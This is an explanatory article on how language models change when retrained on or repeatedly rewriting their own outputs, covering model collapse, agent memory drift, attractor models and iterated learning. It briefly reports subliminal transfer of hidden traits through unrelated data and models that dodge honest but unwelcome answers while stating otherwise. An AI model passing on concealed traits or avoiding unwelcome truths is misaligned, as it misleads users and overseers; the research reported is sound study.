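# Cumulative change when language models repeatedly retrain on or rewrite their own outputs

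## Two ways a model's output becomes its next input

A language model is a computer system that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. Most of their output goes only to people, but some becomes input to a model. A company may train a new model on it, or a model may receive it with an instruction to rewrite it. Each round starts from the previous round's output, so small changes can accumulate. One round is called a *generation*.

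Researchers study two loops of this kind. In a *retraining chain*, each model trains on text that the previous model wrote. In a *transmission chain*, the model stays the same and repeatedly rewrites a text, starting each time from its last version, as in the game of telephone.

### How a language model writes and learns

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, take as their example the words "so long and thanks for". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. In a toy version with a vocabulary of four, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities for the longer text and draws again. This is *sampling*. (The units are really *tokens*, which are words or parts of words.)

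A setting called *temperature* controls how much luck enters the draw. The model first gives each token i a raw score uᵢ, and the program turns the scores into probabilities by the rule

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the probabilities are the ones above. At 0.5 the share of "all" rises to 0.59 and at 0.1 to 0.95, while at 10 it sinks to 0.27, hardly more than its rivals get. Temperature 0 conventionally means always taking the likeliest token, so the same model with the same prompt gives the same text every time.

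In a loop, temperature also affects the next generation's input. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, point out that a low temperature prunes rare words and phrases from the generated text, which becomes the next training set. Temperature 0 removes the randomness in sampling but doesn't stop a text from drifting. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) measures how much more or less certain a text sounds after a model has rewritten it, and finds 9 to 20 percent more distortion at temperature 0 than with ordinary sampling. Some of the change in a loop therefore comes from the model's own tendencies rather than from random sampling.

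Those leanings are stored in the *weights*, the numbers the network uses to turn a text into next-token probabilities. To set the weights, a training program runs the model on existing text, checks what probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token likelier. *Fine-tuning* continues this process on new text, starting from a trained model. A variant, preference training, uses pairs of replies, one chosen and one rejected, and adjusts the weights to favour the chosen one. Prompting doesn't change the weights. According to Jurafsky and Martin, it changes only the context and the activity in the network, and whatever the model picked up from a conversation is lost when the conversation ends.

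Ordinary fine-tuning treats human and generated sentences the same way. If the earlier model had a one-in-twelve chance of choosing "that" after "so long and thanks for" and happened to choose it, the next model is trained with "that" as the correct next word.

### The retraining chain

Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, ran a simple version of the loop on small models of 1 to 4 billion weights. In each generation, the current model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, each 8 to 16 words long, at temperature 1. A quality filter kept 2,100 of the continuations. Liu and Han then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on these to produce the next generation's model, which received its own set of openings. The filter matters because any bias it has towards one sort of text recurs in every generation.

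In this design only text crosses from one generation to the next. Write M₀ for the base model, Dⱼ for the text that trains generation j, and FT for fine-tuning. Then each model is

Mⱼ = FT(M₀, Dⱼ)

and the alternative, in which training continues from the last model, is

Mⱼ = FT(Mⱼ₋₁, Dⱼ).

The second line differs by one subscript, but it means that each model inherits its predecessor's weights as well as its text. When every generation restarts from M₀, the twentieth model has had the same amount of fine-tuning as the first. It is connected to the models in between only through text, so anything they learned that left no trace in the text is lost. When training continues from the previous model, the twentieth model has accumulated twenty rounds of weight changes.

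Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested both continued training and restarts using preference training. They gave a model a trait, such as superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained it to prefer the latest model's replies to the original model's. The trait kept growing with continued training, in some runs to an extreme, but mostly did not grow with restarts. Liu and Han, using ordinary fine-tuning, found no such difference in the one model on which they compared the two methods. Its text was as varied and as predictable after three generations of continued training as after three restarts, and both measures stayed level through the fifth generation. Changes can therefore accumulate when each generation inherits the previous one's weights, but they don't always.

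A model's written answers can pass on almost all of its improvement to another model. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) describes a model that improves at mathematics by training on its own answers. The experimenters then froze the improved model, had it write answers, and trained a fresh copy of the starting model only on those answers. On a standard set of problems, the copy scored within about an eighth of a percentage point of the improved model (with a margin of error of nearly two points) and 24 points above a copy trained on answers from the unimproved model.

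Text can also pass on a model's traits that no reader would find in it. Xie and Hu describe experiments on *subliminal learning*, in which a model that prefers owls generates data unrelated to owls, and a second model fine-tuned on that data acquires the same preference. This happens only when both models derive from the same base model. A retraining chain that restarts from the same base model in each generation always meets that condition.

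Most real training mixes generated text with human text. Xie and Hu write the mixture as

Dₜ = (1 − λₜ) D₀ + λₜ pₜ

where D₀ is the human data, pₜ is what the current model writes, and λₜ is the share of generated text in round t. At λ = 1 the chain feeds on itself alone. Anything lower leaves an *anchor*, something that ties each generation to the starting point. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) presents a loop with a good deal of anchoring. Each round continues from the last round's weights and adds newly generated text to the training set, but the generator works from the original human documents every time.

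Synthetic training data is the everyday case. For Trinity Large, a language model from the company Arcee, the data firm DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of text, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). About 6.5 trillion of those were web pages that a model had rephrased. Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens. This example covers only one generation, and the rephrasing started from existing web pages, so it is far from λ = 1. At λ = 1, researchers most fear *model collapse*, a loss of information about the original data over the generations.

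### The transmission chain

Here nobody trains anything. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, start with a short text, for example an invented news story about a city renovating its libraries. They hand it to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash with a fixed instruction: "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." Whatever the model writes goes, with the same instruction, to a new call of the same model, which has no record of the earlier calls. They repeat this 100 times at temperature 1, and run 100 separate chains for each condition they test. In their notation

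sₜ₊₁ ~ T(sₜ | C)

which reads: the next text is a random draw that depends on the current text sₜ and the constant instruction C. (T here stands for the model, not the temperature.)

When a model repeatedly rewrites its own output, each step passes only its text to the next. The model's weights don't change, so earlier steps can affect step 40 only through the text produced at step 39. If a figure such as the library budget drops out of the text at step 5, the model can't look it up at step 6. It can only leave the figure out or make one up from its weights.

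In a variant described in *Anchored or Drifting* (2026), a language model continues a text within a sliding window, with no instruction to rewrite it, and its own words gradually replace the original ones. Temperature then controls how much of the previous state remains after each step.

People who use AI *agents*, language models that can act by calling other programs, already run something close to a transmission chain. An agent's weights stay fixed while it works, so it has to keep notes to learn from experience, and many systems have the model tidy and condense those notes as it goes. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced a feature called "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and restructures its memory. The developer can have the changes applied automatically or check them first.

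Repeatedly rewriting notes can make them less useful. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 19 visual puzzles that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could solve every time without notes. They gave it the correct solutions and had it write and rewrite notes as it went through the puzzles one by one. When it used these notes, its success rate on the same puzzles fell to about 54 percent. When it wrote its notes in a single pass over all the solutions, the rate stayed at 100 percent. The material was the same in both cases, which suggests that the rewriting caused the drop.

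A single edit can look harmless. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) describes an agent whose user planned to found an academy. The agent's stored note turned the plan into a present fact, recording that she "is actively building" it. An agent's notes are a messier case than a relayed news story because new experience is added at every step, and some of it could in principle correct the errors.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports a method outside both loops, in which a 27-billion-parameter model edits its own weights directly, without training, and gets better at problems it has never seen.

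### How to measure the change

*Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If the model gives a text of n tokens probability P, the perplexity is P raised to the power −1/n. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model predicted each token as well as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

Researchers use perplexity in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is to test the retrained model on human text it has not seen, where rising perplexity means the model is getting worse at predicting human language. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) does this with a very simple model that predicts each word from the two before it. After a model that started from Darwin had trained for twelve generations only on its own output, its perplexity on human text had grown 7.7-fold. For one that started from Melville, it had grown 4.1-fold. The other way is to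 score the chain's text with a fixed outside model, as Liu and Han do. High perplexity then means the text is strange, but low perplexity doesn't necessarily mean it is good, because a phrase that has just occurred five times is very easy to predict a sixth time. Roe and colleagues address this by also scoring short blocks of text without their surrounding context.

The *share of unique word sequences* measures repetition directly, as the fraction of all runs of four consecutive words in a generation's output that are unique. In Liu and Han's experiments the figure starts at about 0.98 or above, and it drops towards zero when every text contains the same stock phrases. It does not detect nonsense. By the third generation, one of their models was producing long strings of brackets and punctuation, but it still scored close to 1 because no two strings were alike.

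An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, computed so that similar texts get similar lists. The *embedding distance* between two texts (often one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists) roughly measures how much they differ in meaning. Ghafouri and Ferrara use this distance to compare each relayed text with the original. Liu and Han compare the average embedding of a generation with that of the first. Distance from the start doesn't show the direction of change, so two chains that are equally far from the start may still be far from each other.

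A *trait score* is a second model's rating of how strongly a reply shows a given trait. Roe and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate each reply from 1 to 100 for the trait, and separately for coherence. They count a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round of retraining or later is at least 15 points higher than in the model that began the chain. The threshold is that high because GPT-4o-mini's ratings are noisy. A trait can reach it through many small increases, but one that rises by ten points and stays there is not counted.

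### Stated values and values in behaviour

To track changes in a model's values, researchers first have to decide where to look for them. A model's *stated values*, the ones it writes down or gives when asked, may differ from those its behaviour shows. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose. All 20 tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The paper cites Huang and colleagues, who found that different models state nearly identical values but often act otherwise.

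*Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the values that models endorse in the abstract with their choices in concrete scenarios. The measured gap between the two depends partly on the questionnaire. They agree much better when models can answer "no preference" to the abstract questions. When models can also abstain in the scenarios, many do so nearly every time, and the agreement falls to zero or below.

When a model rewrites a statement of its own principles, its stated values change, but its weights and any dispositions they hold do not. Retraining changes the weights, so it may alter how the model behaves even if the principles it professes stay the same. A finding about stated values is therefore weak evidence about dispositions, and vice versa.

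Either way, each step may be small. Suppose each generation shifts a trait by one point on the hundred-point scale, too little to notice from one generation to the next. After fifty generations, the trait could be fifty points from where it started if every shift went in the same direction, or close to where it started if the shifts mostly cancelled out.

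## Random walk, directed drift and attraction

Whether fifty small shifts add up or cancel out depends partly on what each step does to the changes before it. A step can preserve them, shrink them or enlarge them. Let x(t) be some measured property of a chain after t generations, such as a trait score or the length of a text. One equation covers the main cases:

x(t+1) = l + s(x(t) − l) + noise

Here l is a fixed reference value, x(t) − l is the chain's distance from it, and s is the fraction of that distance left after one step. The noise is drawn at random at each step and averages zero. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, fit an equation of this form to language-model chains, treating 50 successive rewrites as one step.

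### What s determines

When s lies between −1 and 1, each step removes part of the distance to l, and the chain approaches l wherever it starts. This makes l an *attractor*, a state that chains from many starting points approach and return to after small disturbances. Ignoring noise, the distance after t steps is sᵗ times the starting distance. For positive s, the distance halves every ln 2 / (−ln s) steps. This *half-life* is about 6.6 steps at s = 0.9.

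When s = 1, l cancels out and the equation shrinks to x(t+1) = x(t) + noise. The chain takes independent steps from wherever it happens to be, and nothing draws it back. That is a *random walk*. With a constant push b in each step, it becomes *directed drift*:

x(t+1) = x(t) + b + noise

Single steps can still go either way, but on average they go in the direction of b. Fossil researchers call the random walk an "unbiased" random walk and directed drift a "biased" one, as in *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions* (2024).

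When s is below 1, a push at every step produces only limited change. It moves the attractor from l to l + b/(1 − s), where the pull back cancels the push and the chain stops drifting. With b = 0.02 and s = 0.9, the total displacement is 0.2, however long the chain runs.

Two other ranges of s matter less often. When s is negative, each step overshoots l, so the chain alternates between the two sides. An attractor can also be a cycle. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found that models which keep paraphrasing a sentence tend to switch between two sets of wordings. When s is above 1, every difference grows. At s = 1.05, an offset of 0.1 grows to 1.15 in fifty steps, with most of the growth coming late.

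An operation is *idempotent* if repeating it changes nothing further. Converting a text to lower case is an example. The noise-free equation behaves this way at s = 0, where every chain jumps straight to l. But an idempotent operation doesn't always have a single endpoint. Lower-casing removes the capitals and leaves the words alone, so the result still depends on the starting text.

### Fifty steps with the same noise

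Suppose the noise at each step has a standard deviation of 0.1 and many chains start from the same value. In a random walk the variances of the steps add up, so after fifty steps the standard deviation between chains is 0.1 × √50, or about 0.71. With s = 0.9, each step also multiplies the earlier noise by 0.9, so the standard deviation levels off at 0.1/√(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.23, coming within a few percent of that by step 15.

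| Pattern | Average position after 50 steps | Spread between chains | Part of a starting difference that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk (s = 1) | at the start | 0.71 | all |
| Directed drift (s = 1, b = 0.02) | 1.0 from the start | 0.71 | all |
| Attraction (s = 0.9) | at l | 0.23 | 0.5 percent |
| Attraction with a push (s = 0.9, b = 0.02) | 0.2 from l | 0.23 | 0.5 percent |
| Slow attraction (s = 0.98) | 64 percent of the way to l | 0.47 | 36 percent |

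The last column is sᵗ again. At s = 0.9 it is 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, so two chains that began 1.0 apart differ on average by only 0.005, and the starting value hardly matters. Directed drift preserves the full starting difference because it moves all chains by the same amount. Noise alone still causes about 8 percent of individual drifting chains to end up displaced in the direction opposite to the drift.

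### Telling the patterns apart

One test the table suggests is to run many chains from the same start and track how far they spread apart. Cooper, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *A cautionary note on the use of Ornstein Uhlenbeck models in macroevolutionary studies*, explain that when species' traits evolve by a random walk, their variance grows in proportion to time, while attraction pulls them back like a rubber band. Spread alone can't distinguish a random walk from directed drift, so the researcher also has to check whether the average moves.

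Another test is to start chains from different values and plot each chain's end value against its starting value. After n steps, the line through these points has slope sⁿ, where s is the slope after one step. The slope is 1 if the chains keep their initial differences and approaches 0 as those differences disappear.

Another test is whether, within a single chain, a step up tends to follow a step down. In a random walk successive steps are uncorrelated, and the same is true of directed drift once the average step is subtracted. Attraction produces a negative correlation, because a chain that noise has carried away from l tends to come back. But once the chain has settled, the correlation is −(1 − s)/2. At s = 0.9 that is only −0.05, which is too weak to detect in fifty steps.

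Measurement error easily swamps the negative correlation between successive changes that attraction produces. If a rater scores one generation too high, the trait appears to jump up and then fall back, even if it never moved. If the rater's error is as large as the noise in the steps, a pure random walk shows a correlation of −1/3, more than six times what real attraction at s = 0.9 produces. Cooper and colleagues found that very small errors in the data could badly distort such inferences. Grabowski, Pienaar and colleagues (2023) reply in *A Cautionary Note on "A Cautionary Note …"* that standard methods correct for this. With language models, a correction should be fairly easy, since the experimenter can have the same text rated several times to estimate the error.

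The most direct test is to edit the text partway through a transmission chain, say at step 20, and continue the edited and unedited versions side by side, with several runs of each. If the average difference between them persists, nothing is pulling the chain back. If it shrinks by the same fraction at each step, that fraction gives s. Palaeontologists can't do this to a fossil lineage, so they have to rely on the other tests.

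### Why short chains mislead

If each step keeps 98 percent of a chain's offset from the attractor (s = 0.98), 90 percent of the starting offset remains after five steps. The spread between chains is then 0.215, compared with 0.224 for a random walk. Telling the two apart reliably would take more than a thousand chains. After fifty steps the spreads are 0.47 and 0.71, and about twenty chains are enough.

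Slow attraction can also look like directed drift. A chain that starts 1.0 below its attractor moves up by 0.02 on average in the first step, the same as the drifting chains in the table. After five steps it has moved 0.096, while they have moved 0.1. It slows noticeably only later. A steady trend over a few generations could therefore still end at an attractor, and it gives little idea where that attractor would be.

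Extrapolating to the attractor is risky because a small error in the slope can move it a long way. The equation can also take the form x(t+1) = I + s·x(t), which gives the attractor as l = I/(1 − s), the formula that Perez and colleagues use. With I = 0.02 and s = 0.98, l is 1.0. If the true s is 0.99, l is 2.0, so an error of 0.01 in the slope changes the endpoint by a factor of two. Cooper and colleagues warn that fitting attraction models sometimes gives a long-term mean far outside the range of the data.

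Directed drift can also go unnoticed. With a push of 0.02 and noise of 0.1 per step, about a third of chains are below their starting value after five steps. The effect of the push grows in proportion to t, while the spread grows in proportion to √t, so the two are equal at step 25 and the effect of the push is larger after that. Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, make the same point about human evolution: a weak but persistent pressure looks like noise over short periods and like a trend over long ones. Ergon (2026), in *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, found that the average step was often easy to estimate, except where it was small compared with the variance of the steps.

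Fossil series seldom show a clear trend. In the palaeontologist Hunt's classification of 251 series, presented in the Paleontological Society's *Evolution in Fossil Lineages*, directional change fitted best in 5 percent, a random walk in 49 percent and stasis, meaning little net change, in 46 percent. More sensitive methods raise the directional share to 13 percent, according to Ben‐Dor and Barkai, and Hunt acknowledged that many trends may be too brief to appear in the fossil record. These proportions don't apply to language models, but measurements of model outputs can also be too coarse to detect a trend.

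Cooper and colleagues simulated traits that evolved by pure random walk, then used a standard test to choose between a random walk and attraction. The test should have wrongly favored attraction in 5 percent of cases, but with only 25 species its error rate was about 10 percent, and 19 percent when new species had appeared at a rapidly rising rate. Grabowski and colleagues repeated part of the study and found error rates of up to 16 percent, but they also examined how strong the supposed attraction was. At most 4 percent of runs in any setting clearly indicated a half-life shorter than the whole simulated history. In the other runs that favored attraction, the estimated effect was so slow or so uncertain that a careful reader would not have taken it for more than a random walk.

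Grabowski and colleagues make the stronger case, at least for interpreting chain experiments. Random walk and attraction lie on a continuum, so it is useful to estimate a half-life, with its margin of error, and compare it with the length of the chain. Five generations of retraining can rule out a half-life of two generations but can hardly rule out one of 34, which corresponds to s = 0.98.

### When chance picks the resting place

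In the equation, chains that settle do so around l, but on a scale with ends, a chain can settle without being pulled toward any such value. The Wright–Fisher model of *genetic drift* is an example. Suppose a population starts with ten copies of a gene, five of version A and five of version B. Each new generation consists of ten random draws, with replacement, from the previous one. Despite its name, genetic drift has no preferred direction. *Structural Drift* (2012) compares it to Gambler's Ruin, in which a player keeps betting until the money runs out.

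Neither version has an advantage, so A's expected share in the next generation always equals its present share. But if either version drops to zero copies, no later draw can bring it back. Zero and ten copies of A are therefore *absorbing states*, which a chain can enter but not leave, and every population eventually reaches one of them. Since A's expected share stays at one half, and its final share must be 0 or 1, half of all populations end up with only A. A version that starts with one copy in ten becomes the only version in one population out of ten.

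A researcher's conclusions about these populations would depend on the quantity measured. Diversity, measured as the chance that two random draws from the same population differ, falls on average by a factor of 0.9 per generation. After fifty generations only 0.5 percent of it remains, the same as in attraction with s = 0.9 and l = 0. Yet the share of A, averaged over many populations, is still one half. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (2022) describes both effects: drift reduces the number of variants within a population and makes populations differ more from each other. Drift is slower in larger populations, and with a thousand copies, 95 percent of the diversity remains after fifty generations.

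Retraining chains can lose rare words in much the same way, when a word happens not to occur in one generation's text. The loss can last a very long time, though it is not strictly permanent, because a language model gives every token at least a tiny probability.

Whether a chain settles is therefore a separate question from what determines where it settles. The endpoint is determined by the system when there is a single attractor, by chance in genetic drift, and by the starting text in lower-casing. Telling these cases apart requires several chains from each of several starting points, because a single chain that has settled could be any of the three. If chains from the same starting point end in different places, chance is involved. If they agree with each other but not with chains from other starting points, the starting point matters. A developer can predict the same endpoint for every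 run if the system determines it, but can predict only the probabilities of different endpoints if the outcome depends on chance.

The causes can also combine. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) describes two rival customs. Each follower of a custom adds one follower of the same custom to the next generation and takes 0.1 away from the other. These numbers imply that the gap between the two shares grows by a factor of 1.22 per step, so a majority of 51 to 49 takes over completely in about twenty steps. Each of the two endpoints has a *basin*, the set of starting states from which a chain approaches it. Near an even split, a small accident determines which basin the chain enters. If each follower adds 0.1 to the other custom instead, the factor is 0.82 and the even split becomes an attractor. A majority of 90 to 10 then shrinks to 55 to 45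 in ten steps, and the effects of accidents fade.

### Where the word "attractor" comes from

Perez and colleagues took the term "attractor" for their telephone games from *cultural attraction theory*. The anthropologist Dan Sperber outlined the theory in 1996 to explain why folktales and recipes stay recognisable although people seldom copy them exactly. Claidière and Sperber (2024) argue in *Cultural Attractors* that people may change a tale every time they pass it on, and it will still be stable in the population if their changes tend towards the same points. Claidière and colleagues give the example of a lecturer who misspells a word. Pure copying would pass on the mistake, but a student who knows the word writes it correctly in her notes, so her knowledge keeps the spelling stable. A language model's weights can likewise stabilise a text the model rewrites, for better or worse.

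The rival view, cultural selection, is that culture stays stable because people copy it faithfully, and changes because they choose which versions to copy. Both sides now accept that both processes occur but disagree about how much each contributes.

Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, found four meanings of "attractor" in use: a pattern in how individuals transform what they learn, a point around which variants cluster, a variant that becomes more frequent, and an equilibrium. Buskell uses Claidière and Sperber's model of smoking to show that these can differ. Each newcomer picks an older smoker to learn from, with a preference for people who smoke ten cigarettes a day, and then adjusts the habit towards either five or twenty-five. Without the preference, the population gathers at five and twenty-five, but with a strong enough preference it gathers around ten, even though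 nobody adjusts towards ten. In a retraining chain with a quality filter, the filter similarly selects which texts the model learns from and the model then changes them, so the texts need not end up where the model's own biases alone would take them.

Claidière and colleagues define an attractor as a type whose relative frequency tends to increase, but in one of their own examples the attractor then depends on the starting point. They model an English-speaking community that borrows the word "data". At first almost everyone says "dar-ta", but "day-ta" fits English better and rises to a stable 86 percent, so "day-ta" is the attractor. If the same model starts with almost everyone saying "day-ta", its share falls to 86 percent and that of "dar-ta" rises, which makes "dar-ta" the attractor. The equilibrium is the same in both cases, so it is the more useful notion for chains that may start anywhere.

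Critics have called the theory circular because it explains common customs by their nearness to an attractor, but identifies attractors by which customs are common. Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz (2018), in *Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction*, reply that an attractor is a statistical summary, like a life expectancy, and was never meant as a cause. The explanation has to come from the *factors of attraction*, such as human colour vision or the limits of memory. This reply works, but it also means that fitting an equation to estimate l and s can only describe where chains go and how fast. Finding out why requires changing something, such as the instruction or the model, and seeing whether l changes.

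Scott-Phillips and colleagues add that cultural attraction is probabilistic, whereas physicists and mathematicians usually model attractors as points from which nothing escapes. Because of the noise term, a chain with s = 0.9 has an attractor but still wanders around it. Research on language models draws on both traditions. Perez and colleagues calculate their attractors from a fitted line, as equilibria that a chain may never have reached. Wang, Li and colleagues, who start from the mathematics of dynamical systems, use "attractor" for wordings that recur in their chains. A recurring state is stronger evidence of an attractor than a calculated equilibrium is, especially when s is close to 1.

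## Iterated learning and the pull of the learner's prior

The best-known explanation of why a chain has an attractor comes from research on *iterated learning*, in which each learner learns from data produced by an earlier learner who learned the same way. Under certain conditions, the chain's starting point eventually stops affecting its output, which comes to reflect what the learners favoured before they saw any data.

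That initial leaning is the learner's *prior*. Meylan, Nair and Griffiths (2021), in *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction*, give the example of a listener who hears that someone bought a bear, or perhaps a pear, at the farmers' market. From the context alone, "pear" has a probability of 0.9 and "bear" 0.1. The sound fits "bear" perfectly (1) and "pear" slightly less well (0.8). Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the fit and rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

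P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

Here h is a hypothesis (the word) and d is the data (the sound). The updated probability of "pear", called the *posterior*, is 0.72/0.82, or about 0.88. If the listener then repeats the sentence with a clear "pear", the next person has little reason to think the word was "bear".

### Why the chain forgets its start

In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analysed a chain of learners who share one prior and follow Bayes' rule. Each learner sees data, samples a hypothesis from its posterior distribution, and uses that hypothesis to produce data for the next learner. A learner that assigns a posterior probability of 0.88 to "pear" and 0.12 to "bear" therefore still chooses "bear" 12 percent of the time. They proved that, as the chain grows, the probability that a learner holds hypothesis h approaches its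 prior probability, P(h), whatever data the first learner saw.

The proof is short. Suppose the current learner already holds each hypothesis with its prior probability. The data then have the distribution P(d) = Σₕ P(d | h) P(h). The next learner picks h with probability P(h | d), so the overall probability of h is

Σ_d P(h | d) P(d) = Σ_d P(d | h) P(h) = P(h)

because the probabilities of all possible data under h add up to 1. The prior reproduces itself. A standard theorem about random processes supplies the rest: if every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other, and the chain doesn't cycle in a fixed rhythm, only one distribution reproduces itself and the chain approaches it from any start.

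Statisticians already knew this procedure as *Gibbs sampling*. To sample from a complicated joint distribution of two quantities, they redraw each in turn, given the current value of the other. In iterated learning, each learner draws a hypothesis given the data, then produces new data given that hypothesis. The distribution of these hypothesis-data pairs converges to P(d | h) P(h), in which the hypotheses follow the prior. Griffiths and Kalish also explain the result intuitively by noting that the first learner's data enter the chain once, while the prior acts in every generation.

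A single chain keeps switching between hypotheses indefinitely, but the probability of each hypothesis converges. The attractor is therefore a distribution over hypotheses, and estimating it takes many chains or one very long one.

### A worked example

Take two hypotheses, A with a prior of 0.7 and B with 0.3. Each learner passes on one sign, which points to the hypothesis that the learner holds 65 percent of the time. After a sign for A, the next learner's posterior for A is 0.455/0.56, or 0.81. After a sign for B it is 0.245/0.44, or 0.56. If the previous learner held A, the next one therefore holds A with probability

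0.65 × 0.8125 + 0.35 × 0.5568 = 0.723

and if the previous learner held B, the same sum with the weights swapped gives 0.646. The long-run share p of time in A has to satisfy p = 0.723p + 0.646(1 − p), so p is 0.70, the prior.

The difference between the two probabilities, 0.077, is s in the earlier equation, the fraction of the distance from the endpoint that remains after one step. When the sign is 80 percent reliable, the probabilities are 0.796 and 0.475. The endpoint is still 0.70, but s is 0.32, so the chain takes longer to reach it.

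Now change one thing. Let each learner pick the hypothesis with the highest posterior instead of drawing one at random.

| What each learner passes on | s for sampling learners | Time in A, sampling learners | Time in A, learners who pick the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign, 65 percent reliable | 0.08 | 70 percent | 100 percent |
| One sign, 80 percent reliable | 0.32 | 70 percent | 50 percent |
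| Ten signs, each 80 percent reliable | 0.95 | 70 percent | 84 percent |

At 65 percent reliability, A remains more probable even after a sign for B, so these learners always pick A. At 80 percent, a sign for B lowers the probability of A to 0.37, and the learner picks B. The chain then has a one in five chance of switching at each step, whichever hypothesis it is on, and spends half its time on each. Any prior for A between 0.5 and 0.8 would give the same result. With ten signs, the chain favors A again because learners pick A whenever the signs split five to five.

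Always choosing the most likely hypothesis can also turn a slight preference into a large one. Suppose half of all signs fit A and B equally well, and the rest are 80 percent reliable. A learner with a prior of 0.51 for A chooses A after every uninformative sign, so the chain spends 86 percent of its time on A. With sampling learners, it would spend 51 percent. According to Griffiths and Kalish, the endpoint for maximising learners in general centres roughly on the hypotheses with the highest prior, but it also depends on how much data each learner gets and how noisy the data are.

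With ten signs per generation (the last row of the table), a sampling chain needs about 12 generations to halve its distance from the prior. Once it is in B, it stays there for 26 generations on average, even though the learners favour A, so a researcher who runs only twenty generations could easily mistake B for the endpoint.

### The transmission bottleneck

The linguist Simon Kirby introduced iterated learning as a model of how languages get their structure. In simulations from the late 1990s, described in *Self domestication and the evolution of language*, the first learners received a random word for each meaning. Later learners heard only part of the previous generation's language, a limit called the *transmission bottleneck*. A learner who has never heard the word for a red square can't guess it if all words are arbitrary, but can if the language is *compositional*, with one part of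 the word for "red" and another for "square". Over the generations, the random languages became compositional. *Iterated learning and the evolution of language* (Kirby, Griffiths and Smith, 2014) describes this structure as an adaptation of the language itself to the bottleneck.

One objection is that the programmers built the preference for structure into the learners, and repetition merely brought it out. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* treats this as a serious objection but notes that the size of the bottleneck affected the results of the simulations. The 2007 proof at first seems to support the objection, since for sampling learners the amount of data affects only the speed of convergence.

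Griffiths and Kalish simulated iterated learning in a toy world of four meanings and four utterances, which allows 4 compositional languages and 256 arbitrary ones. When learners sampled, compositional languages appeared about as often as the prior implied, whether each learner saw one example or ten. When learners maximised and the compositional group had a prior of one half, only compositional languages survived with one or two examples per learner, and arbitrary ones began to appear at three. When the group's prior was 1 percent, maximising learners never chose a compositional language, so limiting the number of examples could amplify an existing preference but not create one.

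That contrast may arise only in very simple chains. When Dediu (2009) simulated populations more complex than a single teacher and a single learner, the difference disappeared and both kinds of learner behaved more like samplers.

More recent models suggest that the pull is uneven within a language. In simulations from *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues, 2026), frequent meanings could keep irregular words, while the words for rare meanings came to follow the grammar. That fits the worked example, in which more data per generation meant a weaker pull per step. But when the simulations made parts of meanings frequent, rather than whole meanings, the language failed to pass from one generation to the next.

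Artificial neural networks, which don't calculate with Bayes' rule, show a similar effect. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes an experiment by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik with 300 generations of ten small networks. The networks learned quantifiers, which are words such as "some" or "most". Individual networks learned *monotone* quantifiers more easily than non-monotone ones. Unlike "an even number of", "more than three" is monotone, because it stays true as the number grows. Chains that started from random quantifiers moved towards monotone ones.

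### Experiments with people

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett ran transmission chains as early as 1932, in which each person reproduced the previous person's version of a story or picture from memory. Bartlett thought the reproductions increasingly matched the participants' expectations. But stories and pictures are hard to measure, and nobody had established beforehand what those expectations were.

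Kalish, Griffiths and a colleague addressed both problems in 2007 with a task in which people have a known bias. When people learn how one quantity depends on another, they tend to guess a rising straight line first and to learn it fastest. The experiment had 288 students in 32 chains of nine. Each student saw horizontal bars of various widths, learned by trial and correction the height of the vertical bar that matched each width, and then answered 50 test items without correction. The next student in the chain was trained on those answers. Depending on the chain, the first student learned a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs.

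Of the 32 chains, 28 ended with a rising line, usually reaching it within a few generations. Three ended with a falling line and one had not settled. Because the bias was known in advance, the charge of circularity that critics made against cultural attraction theory does not apply to this result. Eight chains per starting condition are too few to tell whether the three falling lines reflect a minor part of the prior or just slow convergence.

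Repeated learning can also reveal a bias that is barely visible in one person. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* reviews two experiments in which the first learner in each chain was taught an artificial language with unpredictable variation, comparable to two plural endings used at random. The adults in these studies had only weak biases against such variation, but it gradually disappeared as each learner's output was passed to the next.

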